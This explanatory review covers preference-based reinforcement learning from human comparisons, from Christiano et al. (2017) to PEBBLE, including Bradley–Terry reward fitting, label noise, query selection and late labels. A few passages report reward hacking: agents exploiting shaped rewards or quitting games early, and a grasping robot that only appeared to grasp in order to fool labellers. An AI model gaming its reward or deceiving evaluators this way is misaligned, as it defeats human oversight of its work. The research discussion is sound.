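# Preference-based reinforcement learning with noisy and late human labels: Christiano et al. (2017), PEBBLE and their successors

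## How a reward can be learned from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine to act when nobody has written a formula for good behaviour. People watch pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and pick the better clip in each pair. A program uses those choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each moment of behaviour a number. A learning algorithm then trains the machine to get the highest total it can. Most later work starts from the form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) rebuilt the method around an algorithm that reuses old experience. In the training of language models, the approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A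 Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats that as the wider category and preference-based learning as the part of it that relies on relative judgements.

A reward learned from people is affected by their mistakes and delays, because some of their answers are wrong and some reach the reward model long after the behaviour they are about.

### Agents, policies and rewards

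In reinforcement learning an agent (the controller of a robot arm, say) acts in an environment, one time step after another. At each step $t$ it receives a state $s_t$, such as joint angles and the position of a cup, and chooses an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. The environment returns a new state and a reward $r_t$, a single number. What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

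$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

Algorithms differ in how they use experience. An on-policy algorithm learns only from what the current policy has just done, then discards that experience and collects more. An off-policy algorithm stores past steps (state, action, next state, reward) in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, including steps produced by much earlier versions of the policy. This reuse means it needs far less experience. However, the stored rewards become out of date if the reward function changes, as it does when a reward model keeps learning from new answers. Lee and colleagues give this as the reason why their off-policy algorithm is not, by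 itself, robust to a changing reward.

### Why rewards are hard to write

Some tasks supply a reward with almost no extra work. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, give the example of the distance a robot covers while it learns to walk. A reward is harder to specify for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table, two examples from Christiano and colleagues, because it would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. Often the necessary sensors are missing too. Lee and colleagues list what earlier projects installed just to compute a reward: accelerometers to detect a door opening, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to track objects.

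An agent that is rewarded only for success has nothing to learn from if its random moves never succeed. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the designer then has to consider how the reward affects the progress of learning as well as the final behaviour. Intermediate rewards usually go along with success, but not always, and an agent can find ways to collect them without doing the task, which is usually called reward hacking or reward exploitation. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

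Even when a designer can assign numerical rewards, the numbers may be nearly arbitrary. Fürnkranz and colleagues used a simulation of cancer treatment whose original designers had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. The full reward needed four thresholds and eight such scores, and the designers noted that these choices strongly influenced the results. In football, few people would dispute that a corner kick is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much.

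Demonstrations are one way round the problem, but they require somebody who can do the task, which is difficult with a robot that has many joints and a body unlike ours. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging attempts takes less expertise than demonstrating. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) rank the options from most to least expertise required: assigning a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and saying which of two attempts is better.

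Labellers compare two clips instead of scoring one because Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on robot tasks. They report this as an observation from their own work, not a measured rate, but it fits the football case, since only scoring requires the labeller to keep the same scale from one clip to the next. The drawback is that a comparison carries only about one bit of information.

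Deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is far more than people can judge. People therefore label a small sample, and a reward model trained on those labels predicts the reward for the rest. Whether this solves reward hacking is disputed. Kaufmann and colleagues record the objection that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement just as it exploits errors in a reward formula.

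### From choices to a reward model

A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, recorded as one observation $o_t$ and one action $a_t$ for each of its $k$ steps:

$$\sigma = (o_t, a_t)_{t=1}^{k}.$$

A query presents two segments, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, to a teacher, who may be a person or a program standing in for one. The teacher's answer is the label. Christiano and colleagues store it as a pair of weights $\mu = (\mu(1),\mu(2))$ that add up to one: $(1,0)$ if the first segment is better, $(0,1)$ if the second is, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. Christiano and colleagues leave the query out of the data if the teacher cannot compare the segments. Lee and colleagues use the same three codes.

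To learn from labels, one needs a formula that turns rewards into a prediction about choices. Both groups use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $\hat r(o,a)$ for the reward model's output at one step. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first segment is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

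Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the first segment's total minus the second's, so the prediction depends only on the gap between the totals. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that the teacher picks the higher-scoring segment 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

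Fitting the model means choosing the network's weights so that these predictions agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. Write $\hat P_1$ for the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first segment, and $\hat P_2 = 1 - \hat P_1$ for the probability that the teacher prefers the second. Summed over the set $\mathcal D$ of labelled pairs, the loss is

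$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\mathcal D}\,\sum_{i=1}^{2} \mu(i)\,\ln \hat P_i.$$

Lee and colleagues note that fitting the reward network amounts to ordinary binary classification, even though the network itself is not a classifier. Teachers never supply a reward for a single step, so the fitting procedure infers step rewards that would explain their choices. The agent then trains on these inferred rewards.

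### A worked example

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup. In segment A, the arm moves steadily towards the cup. In segment B, it lunges close to the cup, then knocks it away. The partly trained reward model gives the three steps of A the rewards 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 1.0. It gives the three steps of B 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4, a total of 0. The totals differ by 1, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is $e^1/(e^1+e^0) = 0.731$.

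If the teacher does prefer A, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If the teacher prefers B, it is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$. A tie takes half of each, 0.813. (A tie can never bring the loss to zero. The best available is $\ln 2 = 0.693$, at equal totals.)

The direction of learning comes from the slope of the loss. For any single step reward in A the slope is $\hat P(A\succ B) - \mu(A)$, and for any step in B it is the same number with the sign reversed. Gradient descent moves each reward against its slope. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the six rewards as free numbers and take one step with a learning rate of 0.1:

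| Label | Loss before the step | Change to each reward in A | Change to each reward in B | New predicted chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better | 0.313 | +0.027 | −0.027 | 0.762 |
| B better | 1.313 | −0.073 | +0.073 | 0.637 |
| Equal | 0.813 | −0.023 | +0.023 | 0.703 |

In the table, the label "B better" moves the rewards 2.7 times as far as "A better" because it contradicts the prediction. The more surprising a label is, the further it moves the rewards, whether it is a correction or a mistake. Each label also moves all three steps of a segment by the same amount. B's opening lunge towards the cup had the highest reward of the six steps and may have been a good move, but its reward falls with the others when A wins. It takes many labels to separate good steps from bad ones. This is possible because one network produces all the rewards, so the reward for a movement rises again if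 that movement turns up in winning segments elsewhere.

### What the labels leave open

Adding 2 to every reward in the example raises A's total to 7 and B's to 6, but the gap is still 1, so the predictions don't change. As long as the two segments of a pair have the same length, no number of labels can determine this offset. If every episode (one run of the task) lasts equally long, the offset does no harm, since it raises the return of all policies by the same amount. It does matter when the agent can end an episode early, because the same labels fit both all-positive rewards, which favor prolonging the episode, and all-negative rewards, which favor ending it quickly.

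Labels constrain the scale of the rewards only because the formula treats the teacher's noise level as known. Doubling the rewards raises the gap from 1 to 2 and the predicted chance that the teacher prefers A from 73% to 88%. If we add an unknown factor $\beta$ for how sharply the teacher discriminates, the probability becomes $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. A gap of 2 with $\beta = 0.5$ then predicts the same choices as a gap of 1 with $\beta = 1$, so labels determine only the product $\beta\Delta$. If the teacher never errs, even the product has no best value, because once the model ranks every pair correctly, doubling all the rewards always lowers the loss further. The rewards then keep growing until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops them.

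Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the scale as arbitrary and normalise the reward model's outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, which was 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. The choice of scale would make no difference to an agent that purely maximised return. It matters in practice because an algorithm's learning rate suits rewards of a certain size, and many algorithms add a bonus for varied behaviour, which counts for less when rewards are larger. With the scale set to 0.05, they could keep the Atari settings that others had tuned for the games' real scores.

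### What the formula assumes about people

Under this model, a teacher's preference depends on the sum of the rewards in each clip. Rewards are not discounted within a clip, so it makes no difference whether a good moment comes first or last, though Christiano and colleagues note that adding a discount would be equally reasonable. For a task in which an arm reaches for a dot, they told their labellers that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. A sum can express that preference if the reward falls steeply enough at long range. It is less suited to judgements that rest on one striking moment. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had already suspected in *APRIL* that an expert might like or dislike a whole trajectory because of one fragment.

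The formula also makes errors less likely as the gap grows. At a gap of 5, the predicted chance of picking the worse segment is 0.7%. Earlier papers used different curves for the same idea. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used the normal distribution. *Programming by Feedback*, by Akrour and colleagues, used a straight line. In that model, the teacher guesses when two options are equally good, grows more reliable in proportion to the gap, and is never wrong beyond a certain margin. These curves describe a person struggling to choose between similar segments, but not one who has stopped paying attention or hit the wrong key, which can happen on even the easiest pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore included a 10% chance of a random answer.

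Finally, all labellers share one reward function, and the formula has no term for who gave a label. If half the labellers prefer a fast gait and half a smooth one, and they split evenly on a pair, the best fit is a reward gap of zero, as if they had all called it a tie. Akrour and colleagues anticipated runs with several users, and partly for that reason let the assumed error level vary from label to label, but they still fitted a single utility function.

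Some pairs also cannot be ranked. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguished options that are equally good from options that are incomparable. For example, a doctor may decline to rank two treatments if one leaves a smaller tumour but the other is less toxic. Their framework needs only a partial order, so it can leave such pairs unranked. The Bradley–Terry model scores every segment on a single scale, so the fitted model will rank these pairs even if the "can't tell" answers are discarded from the data.

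### Work before 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two 2011 papers that arrived at the idea independently. One of them, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, set up a loop in which a robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it, and the robot updates an estimate of what the expert values and tries again. They tested it on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. They were motivated by swarm robotics, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward an individual robot should get. A year later, *APRIL* added a rule for choosing which behaviour to show next. The expert compared whole trajectories, and the utility was a weighted sum of the fraction of time the robot spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states. Christiano and colleagues describe the features in this line of work as hand-coded, which is a little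 unfair to *APRIL*, which built them by clustering the robot's own data. With a program doing the ranking in place of a human expert, about 15 rankings were enough on each of two small problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and dosing a simulated cancer patient.

The other 2011 paper came from the group around Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, who developed it into their 2012 framework. The method tries out actions from a given state, compares the results in pairs, and learns to rank the actions without learning a reward. It can therefore use comparisons that a search for the single best action would discard. On the hill-climbing car with nine possible actions, Fürnkranz and colleagues could extract training data from 54% of the states they sampled, against 15% for a method that needed a clear winner.

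Wilson and colleagues' queries came closest to those of the later method. They showed the teacher pairs of short clips, ten steps long on some tasks and a few seconds of riding on a simulated bicycle. Both clips had to begin in the same state, so the method needed a simulator it could reset at will. They assumed a teacher who prefers whichever clip looks more like a hidden target policy, and in their experiments this teacher was again a program. The policies were simple, with 12 to 100 parameters over hand-picked features. On the hill-climbing car, 50 carefully chosen queries worked as well as more than 500 random ones. On a two-link swinging robot, 25 random queries were enough, and choosing them carefully brought almost no improvement.

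*Programming by Feedback* covers wrong labels in more depth than the other early papers. Its learner kept an explicit estimate of how error-prone the user was, and experiments on a 25-state grid world varied both that estimate and the simulated user's real reliability. When the learner assumed the user was less reliable than they really were, the user made more mistakes, because the learner improved more slowly and kept showing pairs of poor attempts that were hard to tell apart. The experiments were very small, with about 30 interactions for the grid world, two for balancing a pole on a cart, and 10 to 24 for getting a small humanoid robot to reach a target pose such as a raised hand.

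Rewards of this simpler kind are still used. *CRED* (2026) fits reward weights to comparisons of trajectory pairs by Bayesian updating, and also searches for environments in which the next comparison would be most informative. But a weighted sum of a few features would not work for the tasks Christiano and colleagues had in mind, which included continuous problems with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games played from raw images. Earlier work in the *APRIL* line had handled continuous problems with four degrees of freedom. The new tasks required neural networks for the reward and roughly a hundred times as many comparisons. Human time rose by less than a factor of ten, because each comparison covered a clip of a second or two instead of a whole trajectory.

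## 2017: how the method of Christiano et al. works

A simulated robot produces behaviour much faster than a person can judge it. Christiano and colleagues therefore designed their method so that the agent never waits for a label once training is under way. It trains on the current reward model, which improves as labels come in.

### Three processes in a loop

The program runs three processes at the same time:

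1. The policy acts in the environment. The current reward model assigns a reward to every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to collect more of it.
2. A selection program cuts pairs of segments from these trajectories and shows them to a person as clips. Each answer goes into a database.
3. A training program fits the reward model to the answers collected so far, using the cross-entropy loss.

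The policy generates trajectories, and people label them. The labels are used to update the weights of the reward model, and the policy then continues training with the updated model.

The processes work at very different speeds. Labellers took three to five seconds to answer an average query. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one person spent less than an hour teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot needed about 900 answers and 70 hours of experience, an average of nearly five minutes of new behaviour per answer.

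An independent reproduction on GitHub, *learning from human preferences*, shows how the exchange can work in practice. Clips are easy to produce and the agent should never stop, so the agent's process adds a clip to the labelling program's queue only when the queue is empty, and otherwise discards it. Answers take human time, so the labelling program never drops one and pauses until it has handed it over. The agent's process and the training process each hold a copy of the reward network, and updates from the training process pass automatically to the agent's copy.

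Christiano and colleagues also changed the environments. Many benchmark tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal without any label. They replaced these endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about like any other part of the reward. On Atari they hid the signals for a lost life and the end of a game. These changes also keep the arbitrary offset in the rewards from doing harm.

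### Learning from a reward that keeps changing

Every update to the reward model slightly changes the agent's task. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods, because others had already used them successfully on problems with a changing reward. These methods estimate which of the current policy's latest actions led to a higher return than expected and make those actions more likely. They are on-policy, so they then discard that batch of experience.

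Discarding the batch helps because a bad reward from the reward model affects only one round of updates, instead of staying in a replay buffer. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, likewise describes on-policy algorithms as a way to lessen the effects of a changing reward. The protection is only partial, because the algorithms also train a second network to predict the expected return, and its predictions are out of date for a while after each change in the reward.

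For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), running 16 copies of the game in parallel and updating the policy after every five steps. They kept settings that worked with ordinary rewards and adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. TRPO normally relies on its limited updates to leave enough time for exploration. But if the reward changes after the policy has settled into one way of moving, the robot may not try the movements that now earn more reward. They set the bonus at 0.01, or 0.001 for a swimming robot.

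The disadvantage is that the agent needs a lot of fresh experience, up to 50 million time steps on Atari. A changing reward doesn't strictly require so much. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, switched to an off-policy algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN). Their replay buffer stored no rewards. The program computed them with the current reward model whenever it drew a batch, which is similar to the relabelling that PEBBLE later used.

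### Fitting a network to a few hundred labels

The reward model for the robots has two hidden layers of 64 units, with more than 4,000 weights between those two layers alone, but the main runs with human labels used only 700 labels. A network this large can memorise its labels and still give inaccurate rewards to behaviour that nobody has compared. Christiano and colleagues added several safeguards against this.

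Christiano et al. trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on its own bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample contains as many labels as the database, drawn from it at random with replacement, so some labels appear several times and others not at all. The networks therefore make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging their outputs cancels part of the error. The program normalises each network's output separately before averaging, because otherwise a network whose rewards spread ten times as widely as the others' would dominate the average.

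For each network, the program also holds back a fraction $1/e$ of the labels, about 37%, as a validation set. (A large bootstrap sample misses the same share of the data on average, because the chance that $n$ draws all miss a given label is $(1-1/n)^n \approx 1/e$.) With 700 labels, about 260 are held back to check each network. This keeps a lot of human effort out of training, but it lets the program detect whether the network is memorising.

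The program uses this check to set an L2 penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the squared size of the weights. If the validation loss rises above 1.5 times the training loss, the network fits the training labels much better than new ones, so the program increases the penalty. If the ratio falls below 1.1, the network has room to fit the labels more closely, so the program reduces the penalty. In the version Ibarz and colleagues describe, the penalty's coefficient starts at 0.0001 and changes by 0.1% per training step, so it takes about 700 steps to double. The Atari networks also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so the network can't depend on any one of them.

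The method may not need all of these parts. In the GitHub reproduction, one agent learned to play Pong from a scripted teacher's labels, and another learned from human labels to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro. The reproduction used one reward network and only dropout to prevent memorising. Ibarz and colleagues also used a single network but kept the adaptive penalty.

### Asking where the networks disagree

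The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of segments to show the labeller. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show. Each of the three networks predicts the probability that the labeller will prefer the first segment, and the program shows the pairs with the highest variance among these predictions.

Suppose all three networks give a pair the probability 0.9. The variance is zero, and the teacher's answer would probably add little information. The variance is also zero if they all give 0.5, but they may all have learned that the two segments are about equally good. Predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.107. Here the existing labels support conflicting conclusions, and at least one network will have to change whatever the teacher answers. A rule that picks pairs by the entropy of a single network's prediction, which is highest at 0.5, cannot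 distinguish the second case from a pair the network has learned nothing about.

Christiano and colleagues called their rule for choosing queries a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to choose each query by how much its answer was expected to improve the result (its expected value of information). Ibarz and colleagues found that the rule did no better than random queries on Atari, and the ensemble slowed their reward updates. Early experiments for the GitHub reproduction suggested that random queries gave a better chance of success.

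Later results on robots are more favourable. In the *B-Pref* experiments, Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE on a four-legged walking task. Queries chosen by disagreement or entropy led to higher returns than random ones, even though they drew more ties from the scripted teacher. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement throughout because it had reliably given better policies than the other rules in *B-Pref*. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with different preferences, tested choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times the number of queries, much as in 2017, but measured uncertainty by entropy. The gain over random queries was modest. Newer methods still build on the ensemble. *UBP2* (2026) ranks pairs by the mean of the networks' predictions plus their standard deviation, so a pair scores well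 if the networks favour its first segment or disagree about the pair.

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran PEBBLE on a small navigation task and plotted the segments chosen by disagreement and by random selection. Both rules often picked behaviour that the current policy no longer produced. Labels on such segments can make the reward model more accurate overall without helping the agent with what it is doing now. This is a good explanation of why informative queries do so little for the agent in methods that draw them from a large replay buffer. It is weaker for the 2017 method, which takes its candidates from the trajectories the policy is producing. The developer who reproduced the method on GitHub wondered whether the rule spends too many labels on strange examples and too few on common situations, which could happen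 in either setting.

### What changes if one answer in ten is random

The assumption that 10% of answers are random allows for slips on easy pairs, which the Bradley–Terry model all but rules out. Let $\hat P$ be the Bradley–Terry probability that the teacher prefers a given segment. With probability 0.9 the answer follows $\hat P$, and with probability 0.1 it is a coin toss, so the overall probability is

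$$\tilde P = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

The loss uses $\tilde P$ in place of $\hat P$. The value of $\tilde P$ always stays between 5% and 95%. Half of the random answers are right by chance, so a 10% rate of random answers produces a 5% error rate on easy pairs.

If the reward model scores segment A ten points above segment B but the human labels B as better, the Bradley–Terry probability of that label is $q = 1/(1+e^{10}) = 0.000045$, so the ordinary loss is $-\ln q = 10.0$. The random-answer term raises the probability to 0.05004 and lowers the loss to 2.99.

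The gradient changes much more than the loss. Without the term, the slope of the loss for each step reward has size $1-q$, which is almost exactly 1 here. Differentiating $-\ln(0.9q+0.05)$ instead gives

$$|\text{slope}| = (1-q)\times\frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q+0.05}.$$

If the reward model is correct, the fraction on the right is, by Bayes' rule, the probability that this answer was a real judgement and not a random one. For a gap of 10 it is 0.08%, so the label affects the rewards about 1,200 times less than it would in the ordinary loss.

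| Reward gap against the label | Ordinary loss | Loss with random answers | Ordinary slope | Slope with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

With the ordinary loss, the more a label contradicts the model, the larger its gradient. With the random-answer term, the gradient is largest at a gap of about 1.5 and then shrinks. The developer of the GitHub reproduction left the term out at first because he or she could not see a way to implement it that would affect the gradients. The table shows that the term affects them a great deal, but mainly for labels that contradict a large gap. The open-source library imitation, which includes a version of the 2017 method, makes the term an optional setting with a default of zero.

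The term also prevents a distortion caused by many small errors rather than one large surprise. Suppose people get 5% of easy pairs wrong. The ordinary formula can match the 95% success rate only with a reward gap of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$, however different the two segments are. If 10% of answers are random, pairs with true gaps of 3 and 10 would have estimated gaps of about 2.3 and 2.9 when fitted separately, so a disaster would look hardly worse than a clumsy step. With the random-answer term, the formula can recover both gaps.

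Researchers who test human perception also have to account for people who stop paying attention, and call how often this happens the lapse rate. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that a lapse rate of 5% lowers the best attainable score to 97.5%, and that including lapses in the fit keeps them from badly distorting the other estimates. In machine learning, the error adjustment in Christiano et al. is a special case of the "forward correction" in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which adjusts a network's predictions for the assumed error rates before computing the loss. If 5% of labels are flipped, the corrected probability is $0.95\hat P + 0.05(1-\hat P)$, which is again $0.9\hat P + 0.05$.

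So the term works well against occasional slips on pairs that the reward model already ranks confidently and correctly. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) explains that such slips need separate treatment because they corrupt easy and hard comparisons alike, and no reward function can account for them. But the term gives little protection in several other situations.

Early in training, all the gaps are small. A wrong label on a pair with no gap keeps 90% of its usual effect, so mistakes in the first batch of labels count almost in full. Selecting queries by disagreement has a similar result later on, because it favors pairs on which the term does less to limit a mistake. For example, if one network gives a segment a 10% chance of winning and the label says it won, the label keeps 64% of its usual effect on that network.

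A correct label also has less influence if the reward model is confidently wrong. Suppose the agent has found a trick that earns a high predicted reward, and a person rightly prefers an honest attempt whose predicted reward is five points lower. The label has only 11% of its usual influence, because the formula discounts a valuable correction just as it would a labeling mistake. The reward model must then be corrected mostly through comparisons with smaller gaps in predicted reward.

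Many labellers can also make the same mistake. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The labels consistently favoured this behaviour, so the reward function that best fit them rewarded looking successful. Assuming that more of the answers were random would not have helped. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

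Finally, the 10% is a fixed guess that the program never checks against the labels. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates between 5% and 10% in their human-labelled runs, and the assumption matches only the 5% rate. If people choose wrongly on 10% of easy pairs, the best fit is $\hat P = 0.944$, and the reward gap again stops growing, this time at about 2.8. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* found that corrections of this kind depend heavily on a good estimate of the noise.

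### How many labels to ask for, and when

Before the robots started learning, labellers made 25% of all the comparisons, using segments from an untrained policy that moved at random. The example command in OpenAI's code release for the method uses the same share, with 175 initial labels out of 700. On Atari, the first batch was 500 labels, or 9% of the 5,500 in a human-labelled run. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on this batch for 200 passes before the agent began to learn, to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model.

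After that, the robot schedule sets the rate of labelling at frame $T$ in proportion to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000}.$$

The labeling rate falls to half its initial value by frame 2 million, a quarter by 6 million and a tenth by 18 million. The Atari schedule has the same form, with 5 million in place of 2 million, but lowers the rate in stages. Ibarz and colleagues used this schedule for runs of 50 million steps. In a run of that length, the formula implies that half of the labels after the initial batch arrive in roughly the first 12 million steps.

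The agent needs a usable reward from the beginning, which favours early labels. But as the policy improves, it reaches situations that the untrained policy never produced and the early labels don't cover. Christiano and colleagues compromised by lowering the labelling rate gradually, to keep some of the budget for these new situations.

The exact shape of the schedule may not matter much. The GitHub reproduction used a constant labelling rate. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with constant, falling and rising rates, using an error-free scripted teacher and the same total number of labels. They found no big gain from varying the rate in most environments.

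On Atari, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. The training program loops over these continuously, and on their hardware it processed about one label for every ten agent steps. Once there are 3,000 labels, each new one replaces the oldest. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the program has dropped the first 2,500, including all 500 from the untrained policy. Without the limit, a new label would be one of 5,500 and have little influence, even if it was the first to show a new kind of behaviour. The disadvantage is that the reward model can lose what it learned from the old labels, such as how bad some early mistakes were.

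### Which choices deal with late answers

The separation into three processes is the only part of the design that directly addresses asynchronous labelling, by letting labellers work at their own pace while the agent trains. To support this, the agent waits once, at the start, until the initial batch of labels has produced a reward model worth learning from.

On-policy learning helps the agent adjust when a group of late answers suddenly changes the reward, but it does not make those answers more relevant to the current policy. The 3,000-label buffer makes the reward model follow the most recently received labels, which may describe old behaviour. If a labeller returns from a break and judges an old clip, the answer enters the buffer as new and may push out an answer about more recent behaviour. The falling label rate spreads a limited budget over the run. The random-answer term accounts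 for wrong labels, not late ones.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that human labels arrived unevenly and followed the intended schedule only approximately. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and could start ten minutes early or late on the robot tasks, or half an hour early or late on Atari. Their instructions were to wait a minute and refresh the page if the server ran out of clips.

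The loss gives an answer the same weight whether it comes after four seconds or four hours, and the published procedure doesn't check whether the networks still disagree about the pair by then. This hardly matters with a scripted teacher, which replies at once, but people can take much longer. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human labellers worked through new clips about every six hours, and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps in each interval. Comparing human and scripted labels in these experiments therefore measures the combined effect of delay and human mistakes.

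## 2017–2018: what the first experiments showed about human labels

Christiano and colleagues tested their method mainly on tasks that already had a reward. They hid the reward from the agent during training and used it to score the agent's behaviour. On each task, they could therefore compare agents trained on human labels, on a scripted teacher's labels, and directly on the ground-truth reward. The scripted teacher always preferred the segment with the higher ground-truth total.

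| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human labels per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Scripted labels per task | 350, 700 or 1,400 | several sets, including 3,300 and 5,500 |
| Length of a clip | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Runs with human labels | 1 | 1 |
| Runs averaged in the other conditions | 5 | 3 |

Most of the labellers were contractors. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and, for Atari, played the game for five minutes first. They were told to choose the clip in which better things happened and to judge each clip only by what they saw in it. One researcher labelled two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The researchers removed a penalty for large motor torques from the robots' original rewards because a viewer can't see torques, so the experiments tested people only on goals that are visible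 on screen.

The experiments with human labels were single runs, which is a serious weakness. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, the developer of the GitHub reproduction describes settings that had once taught a dot to move to the centre of a square but worked in only one of three repeat runs. Small differences between human and scripted labels in the 2017 results could therefore easily be chance.

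### Human time

Answering 700 queries at three to five seconds each takes between 35 minutes and an hour. Christiano and colleagues report that no experiment required more than five hours, which allows about 3.3 seconds for each of 5,500 answers, near the fast end of that range. Ibarz and colleagues later assumed 750 labels an hour, a pace at which 5,500 would take more than seven hours. The labelled clips covered 275,000 of an Atari agent's 50 million steps, or 0.55%.

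At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, while the day of computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, Christiano and colleagues thought there was little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

Christiano et al. also taught agents three behaviours that had no existing reward, and labelled the clips themselves. The one-legged Hopper robot learned from 900 queries to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The Half-Cheetah robot learned from 800 queries to move forward on one leg. In the driving game Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 queries to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background confused it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* compares the backflip with one trained on a hand-written reward, which took two hours to write and produced a less elegant flip. These results are impressive,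 but the evidence for them is a set of videos, and the labellers knew how the method worked.

### Human labels against scripted ones

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 labels nearly matched those trained on the ground-truth reward, though their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, so matching 350 scripted labels took up to about 700 human ones.

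The Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 scripted labels matched or came close to agents trained on the real score. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents with scripted labels got near that level more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a good deal without reaching it. Human labels usually did as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of scripted labels. Often, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 scripted ones, a set 40% smaller.

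With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) report in *Learning through human feedback* that the system did not work at all on Q\*bert or Breakout.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap on Atari: labellers made mistakes, contractors working on the same run were inconsistent with one another, and labels came in at an uneven rate. An uneven rate can leave one short phase of training with many labels and the next with hardly any. No experiment separated these causes, although a scripted teacher could have imitated people's mistakes in one run and their working hours in another. The most direct sign that timing mattered comes from Hopper, where the researchers attributed the agent's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual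 labelling schedule.

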